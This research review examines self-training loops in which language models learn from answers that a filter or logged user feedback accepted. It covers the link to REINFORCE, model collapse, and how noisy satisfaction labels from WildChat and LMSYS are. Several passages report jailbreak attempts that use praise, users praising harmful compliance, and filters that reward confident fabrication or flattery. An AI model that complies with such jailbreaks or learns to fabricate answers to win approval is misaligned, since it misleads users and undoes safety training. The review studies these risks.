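- Accept answers at random. This run keeps the same number of answers as the main run but ignores the ratings, so any difference between the two comes from the filter. The nearest published test is Jin and colleagues' run without their quality filter, which improved the model by 2.5 points on their user-based test, against 23.4 with the filter. Filtering also changes the amount of data, however, and random acceptance would hold that constant.
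- Keep a frozen copy of generation 0, and have it answer the prompts in every round without any training. If the simulated user accepts more of its answers over time, the prompts have become easier or the simulator has changed.
- Use a filter that knows the outcome. The experimenter adds prompts with an answer key, and runs the loop on them once with the simulated user as the filter and once with the key. The gap shows how much damage the false acceptances do. These prompts can still take the form of a conversation. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and generated a user who says where the first mistake is but doesn't correct it.
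- Train on equal numbers of examples. A lenient filter accepts more answers than a strict one, so its model gets more training.
- Repeat the entire loop with several random seeds, the numbers that determine which prompts the computer draws and which words the model samples. A small accident in round 1 affects the data for every later round, so two identical set-ups can drift apart.

Methods can end up with different numbers of training pairs even when the set-up looks identical. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares several ways for a model to judge its own answers. In every round, the model wrote four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. When it scored them, ties left some prompts without a best and a worst answer, and the three rounds had 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 training pairs. Another version of the same model, Mistral-7b-Instruct,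 produced only about 3,000 pairs a round. The methods that didn't produce ties used 4,000. These differences are modest, but drawing the same number of pairs for every method would remove them with no downside.

Each seed requires a full run, so published studies often use few. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues report averages and standard deviations from three runs, but these are three sets of test answers from one trained model. They measure randomness in answering, not in training. Randomness in training probably matters more in a loop with ten rounds. Three full runs per condition would be a reasonable minimum, and a small model makes this practical.

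### Published runs with several rounds

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest multi-round experiment on WildChat. It uses WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which GPT-4 labelled users' follow-up messages as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. DRIFT does its preference training on the dissatisfied conversations, which outnumber the satisfied ones by more than two to one. In each round, the logged reply that the user was dissatisfied with is the rejected answer, and the current model writes a new reply to be the preferred one. This avoids the mismatch because the complaint stays with the reply that caused it, and the model still trains on its own new answers.

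Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two established methods, each with about 4,000 examples. SPIN takes a fixed set of good answers and trains the model to prefer them to its own. Iterative DPO repeats preference training on pairs in which the model wrote both answers. The table shows WildBench scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 48.7 before any training and 49.1 after a warm-up on 491 examples.

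| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Logged reply that satisfied the user | Model's new reply | 42.9 | 37.9 |
| Iterative DPO | Model's new reply, written after seeing the complaint | Model's new reply, written without seeing it | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| DRIFT | Model's new reply, written after seeing the complaint | Logged reply that dissatisfied the user | 51.1 | 51.1 |

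SPIN made the model worse in each round. Wang and colleagues think the fixed set of satisfying replies became stale. A simpler explanation is that the replies, which came from older chatbots, were worse than the model's own from the start. That would fit Kleine Buening and colleagues' result for plain fine-tuning. Either way, experimenters should be careful about using logged replies as examples of good behaviour, even when the user was happy with them.

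DRIFT gained about two points in the first round and none in the second. With all of the roughly 11,000 dissatisfied examples, it went from 50.6 to 51.7. When Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to five rounds, DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while the other methods did best in the first. DRIFT seems stable over five rounds but shows little sign of steady improvement after the first. Wang and colleagues also prove that its training signal doesn't vanish, provided that some minimum share of the pairs remains informative. Only longer experiments can show whether that condition holds.

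DRIFT also differs from a self-training loop in having no filter for the new answers. It assumes that each is better than the reply the user disliked, which is probably true most of the time when a 2024 model's answers are compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures. It also reuses the same prompts in every round, so it can't show what happens as new requests arrive.

The self-rewarding runs in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* are closer in this respect, because in each of three rounds the model writes all the answers and either the model itself or a reward model filters them. But the prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions, and users play no part in the filtering.

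Some experiments that train continuously use simulated users, and the one by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues comes closest to the full design. They gave the opening messages of 100,000 WildChat-4.8M conversations to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to two more turns, privately rating the assistant's last answer from 1 to 5 before writing each message. They used reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's average rating, comparing eight versions of each conversation.

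Training on the simulator's own ratings raised the share of WildBench checklist requirements the assistant met from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using ratings from a separate, larger model gave 41.1%, a difference too small to mean much, and took more than twice the computation, which a loop would repeat every round. But this was one continuous run, with no separate generations to compare. It shows that a simulated user's ratings can improve a small, weak model, but it doesn't show what a fifth or tenth round of retraining would do.

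The user-simulator study has a similar design, except that separate judges give the rewards at the end of each simulated conversation. It also uses a single continuous run for each simulator. Kleine Buening and colleagues updated a model after simulated users' messages for up to 1,500 interactions, changing the users' preferences along the way. The model adapted quickly, but the prompts came from other datasets and the aim was to learn a user's preferred style.

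A brief search found no published experiment that combines logged prompts, a simulated user as the filter and retraining in separate rounds. The search didn't include the name LMSYS-Chat-1M, so such an experiment may exist. Turning Naous, Boutilier and colleagues' set-up into a self-training loop would mostly mean reorganising it. The experimenter would freeze the model while it answered a batch of prompts, train it on the accepted answers, save the result as a new generation and start again with new prompts.

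## Why does training on accepted answers act like reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning on accepted answers trains the model to copy examples that a filter selected, so it pushes the model towards whatever the filter accepts. Corrêa and colleagues proved that this push has the same direction as in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, when an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.

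### The derivation

The proof uses these symbols:

- x is a prompt and y is an answer to it.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x.
- R(x,y) is the reward, which is 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- J is the average reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the share of answers that the filter accepts.
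- N is the number of answers the model writes, and N₊ is the number that the filter accepts.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change θ so that a quantity rises fastest.

REINFORCE tries to increase J. For a single prompt, J is the sum of π(y|x) × R(x,y) over all possible answers. The reward doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = sum over all possible answers of R(x,y) × ∇π(y|x)

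Nobody can add up every possible answer. However, ∇π equals π × ∇log π by the chain rule, which turns the sum into an average over the answers that the model actually gives:

∇J = average of R(x,y) × ∇log π(y|x)

The experimenter estimates this average from N answers. Rejected answers have a reward of 0 and drop out:

∇J ≈ (1/N) × sum over accepted answers of ∇log π(y|x)

Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers reduces a loss L, which is their average negative log probability:

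L = −(1/N₊) × sum over accepted answers of log π(y|x)

Comparing the two gives the result:

∇J ≈ −(N₊/N) × ∇L

REINFORCE moves θ along ∇J to raise the reward, and fine-tuning moves θ against ∇L to lower the loss, so both move it in the same direction. The REINFORCE step is only N₊/N (the acceptance rate) times as long, but a higher learning rate for REINFORCE would cancel this difference.

Suppose a model gives either a sound answer or a confident wrong one, with equal probability. The filter accepts 60% of the sound answers and 80% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more certain. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 300 sound ones and 400 wrong ones. The model has a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of the wrong answer. At even odds, each accepted wrong answer pushes this parameter up by 0.5 and each accepted sound answer pushes it down by 0.5, for a net push of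 50. Both REINFORCE and fine-tuning therefore make the wrong answer more likely. REINFORCE averages the push over all 1,000 answers, which gives 0.05, while fine-tuning averages it over the 700 accepted answers, which gives 0.071.

### Answers from earlier generations

The proof so far assumes that the current model wrote every answer, but Corrêa and colleagues also train on accepted answers from earlier generations. Let λ be the share of older answers in the training data, and π_old the probabilities of the model that wrote them. Fine-tuning on the mixture then acts like REINFORCE with a different reward for each accepted answer:

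reward = (1 − λ) + λ × π_old(y|x) ÷ π(y|x)

The last ratio is an importance weight. Nobody applies this weight to the data. It describes the effect of training on old answers without a correction. If half the data is old, an accepted answer that the old model gave four times as often as the current one has a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. An accepted answer that the old model gave half as often has a reward of 0.75. Old data therefore pulls the model back towards its earlier habits. (The formula omits a constant for the difference between the two models' acceptance rates, but including it has the same effect as changing λ.)

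This is no longer REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1. To recover REINFORCE, the experimenter would have to weight each old answer by the inverse of that ratio. Because the experimenter can save every generation, this weighting is possible here, though it isn't for WildChat's logged replies.

Correcting with importance weights can improve results. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, which raised its average score on three tests from 23.6% to 52.3%. Adding importance weights, with a limit on how far they could move from 1, raised it to 56.1%. Without the limit, the model scored lower than it did with no weights, since a few extreme weights can destabilise training.

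### Where the equivalence stops

Training on accepted answers moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning for one small step, starting from the model that wrote the answers. A real round takes many steps on the same batch, and after the first step the answers are off-policy, meaning they no longer come from the current model. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) shows that REINFORCE takes a single step towards the reward-weighted answers and then samples new ones. Fitting those answers completely before sampling again is a different algorithm, although a model already at REINFORCE's optimum stays there under both.

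Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe fine-tuning on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, meaning a quantity that never exceeds it. A bound of this kind follows from the fact that a positive number u is never smaller than 1 + ln u. Here u is the factor by which training has changed an accepted answer's probability. The answer's contribution to the true reward grows in proportion to u, but its contribution to the bound grows only in proportion to 1 + ln u. The two factors are equal at u = 1, where training starts. If the probability doubles, they are 2 and 1.69, and if it rises tenfold, they are 10 and 3.30. The fine-tuning objective therefore increases less and less as the model moves further from the one that wrote the answers, until the next round supplies new answers.

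Corrêa and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite fit their proof either. In every round they fine-tuned the original model on answers that later generations had written, so even the first training step started from a model that hadn't written them. Restarting from the original model is common practice. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also restarts from the same base model and adds each round's verified data to the earlier data, to avoid drift. If training fits the data closely, the starting point matters little, but the loop then resembles fitting the data completely, which Ghosh and colleagues distinguish from REINFORCE.

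The number of accepted answers per prompt also matters. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that ordinary REINFORCE maximises the average probability of an accepted answer. Averaging over each prompt's accepted answers maximises something close to the logarithm of that probability, which gives more weight to hard prompts. Choosing one accepted answer at random has the same effect on average. With four answers per prompt, a prompt on which the filter accepts 10% of answers gets a weight of 3.4, and one on which it accepts 90% gets 1.1, whereas both would get 1 under REINFORCE. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either version.

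Finally, the equivalence holds only if failed answers get a reward of 0. Many reinforcement learning methods give them a negative reward, which directly makes them less likely. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, this made little difference. On the Qwen model, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for wrong solutions scored 53.9%, compared with 52.3% for training only on correct ones. On a small Llama model, the scores were 24.2% and 25.9%. GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt, did best of the established methods on both models, at 56.3% and 28.4%. Training only on correct solutions improved the models faster than GRPO at first, but their answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

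### Several rounds with an imperfect filter

The example with two answers shows how the push accumulates. If each generation reproduces its accepted answers in exactly the proportions in which they appear, the update is simple:

new probability = old probability × acceptance rate of that answer ÷ overall acceptance rate

The wrong answer's odds grow by a factor of 80 ÷ 60 = 4/3 in every round. Its share of answers rises from 50% to 57% after one round, 81% after five and 95% after ten. Over those ten rounds, the acceptance rate rises from 70% to 79%. A developer who tracks only acceptance would see steady improvement while the share of sound answers falls from 50% to 5%.

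Keeping old data slows this down. The table shows the wrong answer's share under four choices of training data, assuming each generation writes the same number of answers and the next generation fits the data exactly.

| Training data for each new generation | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest accepted answers only | 57% | 81% | 95% |
| Accepted answers from all rounds so far | 57% | 66% | 70% |
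| 90% latest accepted answers, 10% unfiltered answers from generation 0 | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% latest accepted answers, 50% unfiltered answers from generation 0 | 54% | 57% | 57% |

Accumulating accepted answers dilutes each new batch, but the wrong answer's share still rises every round and would reach 95% after tens of thousands of rounds. Keeping a tenth of the training data unfiltered stops the rise at about 83%, and keeping half unfiltered stops it at about 57%. The unfiltered data in this example is half wrong, so good human answers would keep the wrong answer's share lower.

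More general models give similar results. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) assumes that users repeatedly pick one of several outputs and that the next model trains only on their picks. The average reward then rises towards the highest level the first model could reach, and outputs with lower rewards disappear. Mixing in reference data, such as human work or the first model's outputs, limits how far the model can change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds users whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early advantage takes over completely. With enough reference data, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts.

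A small amount of real data may not be enough to protect a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real photographs into an image model's training data while an attacker manipulated which outputs the filter preferred, and a limited amount did not prevent the damage.

### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues tested their loop on a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, with three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of up to ten blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five Mars rovers that collect samples and take pictures. In Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes to their targets without getting any of them stuck. Each kind of puzzle had 1,000 tasks and its own series of models.

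In every round, the model attempted all 1,000 tasks and a program called VAL checked its plans. The researchers kept the full text of each successful attempt, including the reasoning, and added it to the successes from earlier rounds. If a task had several successful attempts, they kept only the one with the shortest plan, breaking ties by choosing the shorter reasoning. They then fine-tuned the original model on the collection. The table shows the average number of tasks solved in three complete runs of the loop.

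| Puzzle | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The models also became more consistent. The number of tasks that all three runs solved rose from 1 to 105 in Rovers and from 5 to 38 in Blocksworld. But the percentages overstate how good the final models were, because even generation 5 failed about 80% of the Rovers tasks and 90% of the Sokoban ones.

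Later generations found longer plans. In Blocksworld, generation 0 mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while generation 5 found many of up to 35. The average length of the reasoning barely changed, although reinforcement learning often lengthens it. Corrêa and colleagues take the longer plans as evidence that the models learned more than tricks such as formatting their answers correctly.

A serious weakness is that the models were tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Once a generation solved a task, perhaps by luck, the solution entered the training data for the next generation, which was then tested on that task again. The Blocksworld data for generation 5 contained 356 solutions, with at most one per task, so generation 5 could have been trained on solutions to all of the roughly 154 tasks it solved. The longer plans don't rule this out, since an earlier generation could have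 found them by chance. Corrêa and colleagues chose this design to find out how far a model could improve on a set of tasks using only its own solutions. It can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks, though a held-out set of 1,000 puzzles would have been easy to generate.

The same figures suggest that real training fits its data much less closely than the two-answer example assumes. A model that perfectly reproduced its training data would have solved all 356 of those tasks again, but generation 5 solved fewer than half that number. The odds in a real loop may therefore shift by less than a factor of 4/3 per round.

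The experiment also included an unfiltered run, in which the model trained on failed attempts as well as successes. The number of Blocksworld tasks solved rose from 52.0 to 84.3 by generation 3, then fell to 79.3 by generation 5. About a quarter of the filtered run's gain of 102 tasks therefore didn't require a filter. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the unfiltered run's gain to better command of the puzzles' formal language and more reliable instruction-following. The filtered run did much better with far less data. Its fifth generation trained on 356 attempts, compared with 4,017 in the unfiltered run. Keeping several solutions per task made the results worse, as did breaking ties at random.

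A filter can only select from what the model already produces. *The Invisible Leash (2025)* shows that, in an idealised form of training with a reward of 0 or 1, the probability of every correct answer to a question rises by the same factor, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Real fine-tuning can get around this to some extent, because practice on small puzzles may change how the model approaches larger ones. Corrêa and colleagues think their loop works this way: a model that can solve Sokoban puzzles with one box learns from its successes, starts to solve puzzles with two, and then learns from those harder successes.

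### A reward that nobody wrote down

In the planning experiment, the reward is easy to see, because the researchers chose both the checker and the preference for short plans. In the deployment loop, much of the reward depends on users. Corrêa and colleagues mostly have in mind a loop through the web, where people publish the outputs they like and the next model trains on pages that contain them. Publishing an output then has the same effect as giving it a reward of 1, although neither the user nor the company intended to train a model that way. The same applies when a company trains on stored conversations and drops those that seem to have gone badly.

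Corrêa and colleagues warn that this implicit reward may conflict with a model's safety training. For example, suppose many people ask a chatbot for something it should refuse, and some get it to comply. They may post the successful attempts online but are less likely to post the refusals. A new model trained on these posts learns mostly from examples of compliance, which may partly undo its safety training. The developers never decided to reward compliance, so they might not think to check for it. Biases in the filter could also build up over the generations, as the wrong answer does in the two-answer example.

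The planning experiment doesn't test this warning, because its puzzles have no safety aspect and its checker makes no mistakes. The best evidence for gradual drift comes from image models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, even without an attacker, a simulated preference for certain kinds of picture made a model produce more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of ten categories. Ferbach and colleagues found that filtering images by a classifier's confidence also produced biases. A language model with separate safety training might resist such drift at least for a while.

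A company has the rejected conversations as well as the accepted ones, so it can compare them to find out what its filter favours, such as length, flattery or compliance. This is harder when the selection happens on the web, because nobody knows which outputs people chose not to publish.

### How does filtering change model collapse?

Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare kinds of output when models repeatedly train on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, and two of them, Ilia Shumailov and Yarin Gal, also worked on the planning experiment. According to Corrêa and colleagues, all the data in the collapse study passed unfiltered from one generation to the next.

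Without a filter, every answer has the same acceptance rate, so an exact fit to unlimited data would leave the model unchanged. Rare answers are lost partly because samples are small. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model writes 1,000 answers, that answer has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, a model that fits the sample exactly will never give it again. Over many rounds, more rare answers disappear this way, whether or not they were good.

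Filtering can make good answers more common if the filter identifies them, which explains why the filtered planning models kept improving after the unfiltered ones had stalled. But filtering doesn't prevent the loss of rare answers, and may speed it up by shrinking the sample. If every answer, including the rare one, has a 70% chance of being accepted, the chance of losing the rare answer in one round rises from 37% to 50%. Filtering also reduces variety by design, because it favours some answers over others. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, the average reward rises fastest when rewards vary most across outputs, and stops rising when they no longer vary.

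Corrêa and colleagues ran their loop for up to ten generations and saw no signs of collapse in the planning tasks. They say it is unknown whether filtering prevents collapse or only delays it. Their loop was also protected by keeping old solutions and restarting from the original model each time. The number of puzzles solved is also a poor measure of variety, because a model could keep its score while losing all but one way of solving each puzzle. It could also keep its score while getting worse at tasks unrelated to planning.

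## Do the logs show whether an answer worked?

Corrêa and colleagues had a program that could check every plan, so they knew which answers had worked. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have no such check. An experimenter would like to know whether an ordinary answer worked, whether it satisfied the user, and what the user wrote next. The logs record only what the user wrote next, and 59% of WildChat conversations have no second user message.

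In the landlord example, the user may have loved an email that the landlord ignored, or disliked a stiff one that got the heater repaired. The user's next message may not mention either reaction.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (answers the chatbot had made up), and least satisfied with refusals. Even a filter that measured satisfaction perfectly would therefore tend to reward a model for making up an answer when it had none.

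### What do users write next?

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat into types. The right-hand column leaves out opening requests because there is no earlier answer for them to react to.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| Another attempt at the same task, with feedback | 26.51% | 36.4% |
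| Another attempt at the same task, without feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% |

More than half of the follow-up messages are new requests, which reveal very little because the user may have got what they wanted or given up. It is just as unclear why a user stops replying. Jin and colleagues explain the scarcity of praise by noting that satisfied users often end the conversation, but frustrated users leave too. In students' ChatGPT logs, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop using the chatbot. Visitors to LMSYS's website had another reason to leave, since many had come only to see how the models compared.

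Even a request counted as another attempt may not mean that the first answer failed. GPT-4o received only the user's two requests, not the reply between them, so it could detect that someone had asked again but not whether the reply was at fault. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, gets an answer, and then asks how different social classes see it. They count this as another attempt with feedback, but it could equally be a follow-up from a user who liked the answer.

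For messages that do react to the reply, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use five categories from earlier work on LMSYS-Chat-1M. These are the categories, with examples for the landlord email:

- Praise: "Great, that's the tone I wanted."
- Rephrasing: the user makes the same request again in different words.
- Correction without a fix: "That's not what I asked for."
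- Correction with a fix: "Leave out the lawyer."
- Request for clarification: "Which law says he has to repair it?"

Researchers generally treat all feedback except praise as negative, but negative feedback doesn't mean the answer was bad for anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected negative feedback from public logs and asked a language model whether each item would apply to every user with the same question. The model judged that 47.9% would. The rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. A person checked 165 of the model's judgments and found 86.1% correct.

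Users can also be wrong. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* disputed an answer because a friend had scored 84 out of 100. A filter that rejects every disputed answer will reject some correct ones, probably most often when users know least about the subject.

### How well can a model detect feedback?

A million conversations are too many to sort by hand, so a language model has to do it. To test how well a model does this, Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of an error in its original labels. For about half of the conversations, two of the researchers labelled the messages independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether the feedback was positive,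 negative or absent, and 0.60 on the exact category. People can therefore label feedback fairly consistently, but far from perfectly.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labelled whole conversations, it chose the right category for 49.0% of messages. On the simpler question of whether a message contained any feedback, it was right only 41.6% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. It found 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. It reached 81.1% on isolated exchanges, but the researchers had picked those because they contained feedback.

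GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and larger models do better. For the WildFeedback dataset, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a list of nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The signs of satisfaction include thanks and praise but also jokes and personal details. The signs of dissatisfaction include requests for a revision and complaints about factual errors or style. GPT-4o found at least one sign in about 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. Requests for a revision made up half of the dissatisfaction, and complaints about factual errors made up about a fifth.

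Four annotators labelled 50 of these conversations, with at least two people on each, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table compares GPT-4o's labels with their final ones. Precision is the share of messages flagged by GPT-4o that the annotators also flagged, and recall is the share of messages flagged by the annotators that GPT-4o also flagged.

| Signal | Precision | Recall | Kappa, GPT-4o and final labels | Kappa, between annotators |
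|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | about 73% | about 73% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Dissatisfaction | 83.3% | 48.4% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o was thus nearly as consistent as the people, but it missed half of the dissatisfaction. The effect of these misses depends on how the experimenter uses the labels. If users complain about 200 out of 1,000 replies, a model with these error rates flags about 116 replies, about 97 of them correctly. Most of the flagged replies can therefore serve as examples of what to avoid. But a filter that accepts every unflagged reply keeps 884, including about 103 that users complained about. The share of replies with complaints falls only from 20% to 12%.

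The choice of labels also strongly affects how much dissatisfaction the logs seem to show. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat-4.8M, and told it to rely only on strong evidence. The table compares their result with the other two, as shares of follow-up messages. The figures for Shi and colleagues assume one opening message per conversation.

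| Study | What counts as negative | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any further attempt at the same task | 43% | 1.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Clear criticism or a pointed-out mistake | 17% | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | Any of nine signs of dissatisfaction | 6% | 1.7% |

The studies nearly agree on how rare praise is, but their estimates of negative reactions differ sevenfold. They used different versions of WildChat and cleaned them differently, which may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' hand labels for 34 WildChat conversations show an even higher rate, with some kind of feedback in about nine out of ten follow-up messages. Two loops could therefore apply the same rule, "reject answers that users disliked", to the same logs and reject very different numbers of answers.

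The reference labels in all of these studies come from people or models that read the conversation afterwards. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) has better labels, because the users themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them in 107 English conversations with ChatGPT. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. The researchers tested whether a model could pick out those messages and scored the results on a measure that combines precision and recall. Random guessing scores 17.8% on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The best detector scored 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%.

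The user's message also added little information beyond the chatbot's reply. A small classifier scored 33.1% given only the user's message and 32.0% given only the reply. The dataset is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both training and test data, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

Some examples show why dissatisfaction is hard to detect. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then for "5 more", and was dissatisfied, although the second message sounds satisfied. Detectors of unusual messages missed it because it was so similar to the one before, but an ordinary classifier caught it. Repetition isn't always a sign of dissatisfaction. A Japanese user repeated a request, telling the chatbot that it had the wrong television programme, but didn't mark the reply as dissatisfying. GPT-5.1 misclassified a pasted line of code as a sign of dissatisfaction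 because it didn't seem to follow from the reply.

### Praise for harmful answers

Negative feedback is very noisy, and Liu and colleagues also found a problem with training on the few answers that users praised. They used Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, to score three sets of user messages from each dataset: 1,000 that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random. In both datasets, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When they read some of these conversations, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused.

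In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise were the worst written on average. Many were jailbreak attempts in which users praised the model to get it to go further. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users praised good answers to specific, demanding requests. The difference in toxicity is small, and most praise is probably innocent. But praise makes up only 1% or 2% of follow-up messages, so even a modest number of jailbreaks could noticeably affect a filter that relies on praise.

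Refusals don't seem to explain much of the negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found refusals in about 2.5% of the replies they sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% of those from WildChat, and the rates were similar whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent. An experimenter can therefore correct for unfair complaints about refusals without losing much data. Correcting for praise of harmful answers is harder, because it requires judging separately whether the model should have answered.

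### Failures that users don't mention

A filter based on users' reactions misses failures that users don't react to. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof tried to measure how common such failures are. They took WildChat's English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew a random sample of 100,000.

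Three language models then tagged each turn in the sample using a list of 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or an expression of frustration by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, to label whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

By this method, 62,557 conversations, or 63%, contained a failure. The user reacted in 12% of the failed conversations and gave no sign of a problem in 79%. In the other 9%, the user noticed some problems and missed others. These are the most common kinds of invisible failure:

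- The walkaway: the conversation stops with the user's goal unmet and no complaint.
- The silent mismatch: the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a slightly different question, and neither side notices.
- The confidence trap: the chatbot states something false with complete confidence, and the user accepts it.

Part of the 79% follows from the definition, because 63% of the sampled conversations have a single turn, and a user who never writes again can't react. In conversations with more than one turn, 50% of the failures were invisible. This figure is more useful for filtering by follow-up messages, because such a filter can work only in these conversations. It suggests that even perfect detection of complaints would miss about half of the failures there.

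These rates depend on the models' judgement. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels, with a kappa of 0.84, when both worked from the reports of tags. When both read the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62. Two labellers who read the same short report will agree more often, even if the report is wrong. The models agreed much less about some of the tags in those reports, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for whether the chatbot had missed the user's intent. For walkaways, kappa was only 0.16 when they read the conversations directly, which is unsurprising because labelling a walkaway largely means guessing why the user stopped typing. All of these figures measure agreement between models, not agreement with people.

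A model seems to be a weaker judge of mistakes that it would not have found itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a small model revise each answer twice, once with a user's complaint about the error and once without. When only the revision with the complaint fixed the error, they asked Gemini 3 Flash which revision was better. Gemini chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but only 72.2% when it needed the complaint.

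This is less of a worry for the original WildChat replies than for newer ones, because Opus 4.6 is far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 single-turn prompts to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 itself. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones. Some of that drop may come from failures that the labelling model missed. Nearly all the remaining failures were invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies.

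The subject of a conversation also affects which failures users mention. Reactions to failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it crash, while mismatches that users didn't mention were associated with creative writing. A loop that filters out answers users complained about would therefore discard a larger share of code than of stories, even if both failed equally often.

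### Turning reactions into graded labels

A loop needs a score for each answer. Peng and colleagues produced scores on a large scale by turning follow-up messages in WildChat-4.8M into graded labels. They kept English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that needed images, tools or outside documents. Then gpt-oss-120b sorted each follow-up message into one of five levels:

| Level | Example from the instructions | Final label |
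|---|---|---|
| Rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Correction of an error | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Satisfaction | "Perfect answer." | 4 |

Two further steps changed some of these labels. Peng and colleagues reasoned that if a user is clearly pleased at one point in a conversation, the replies just before and after on the same topic were probably good too. They therefore relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were within two turns of a positive message and similar to it in meaning. This added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the idea.

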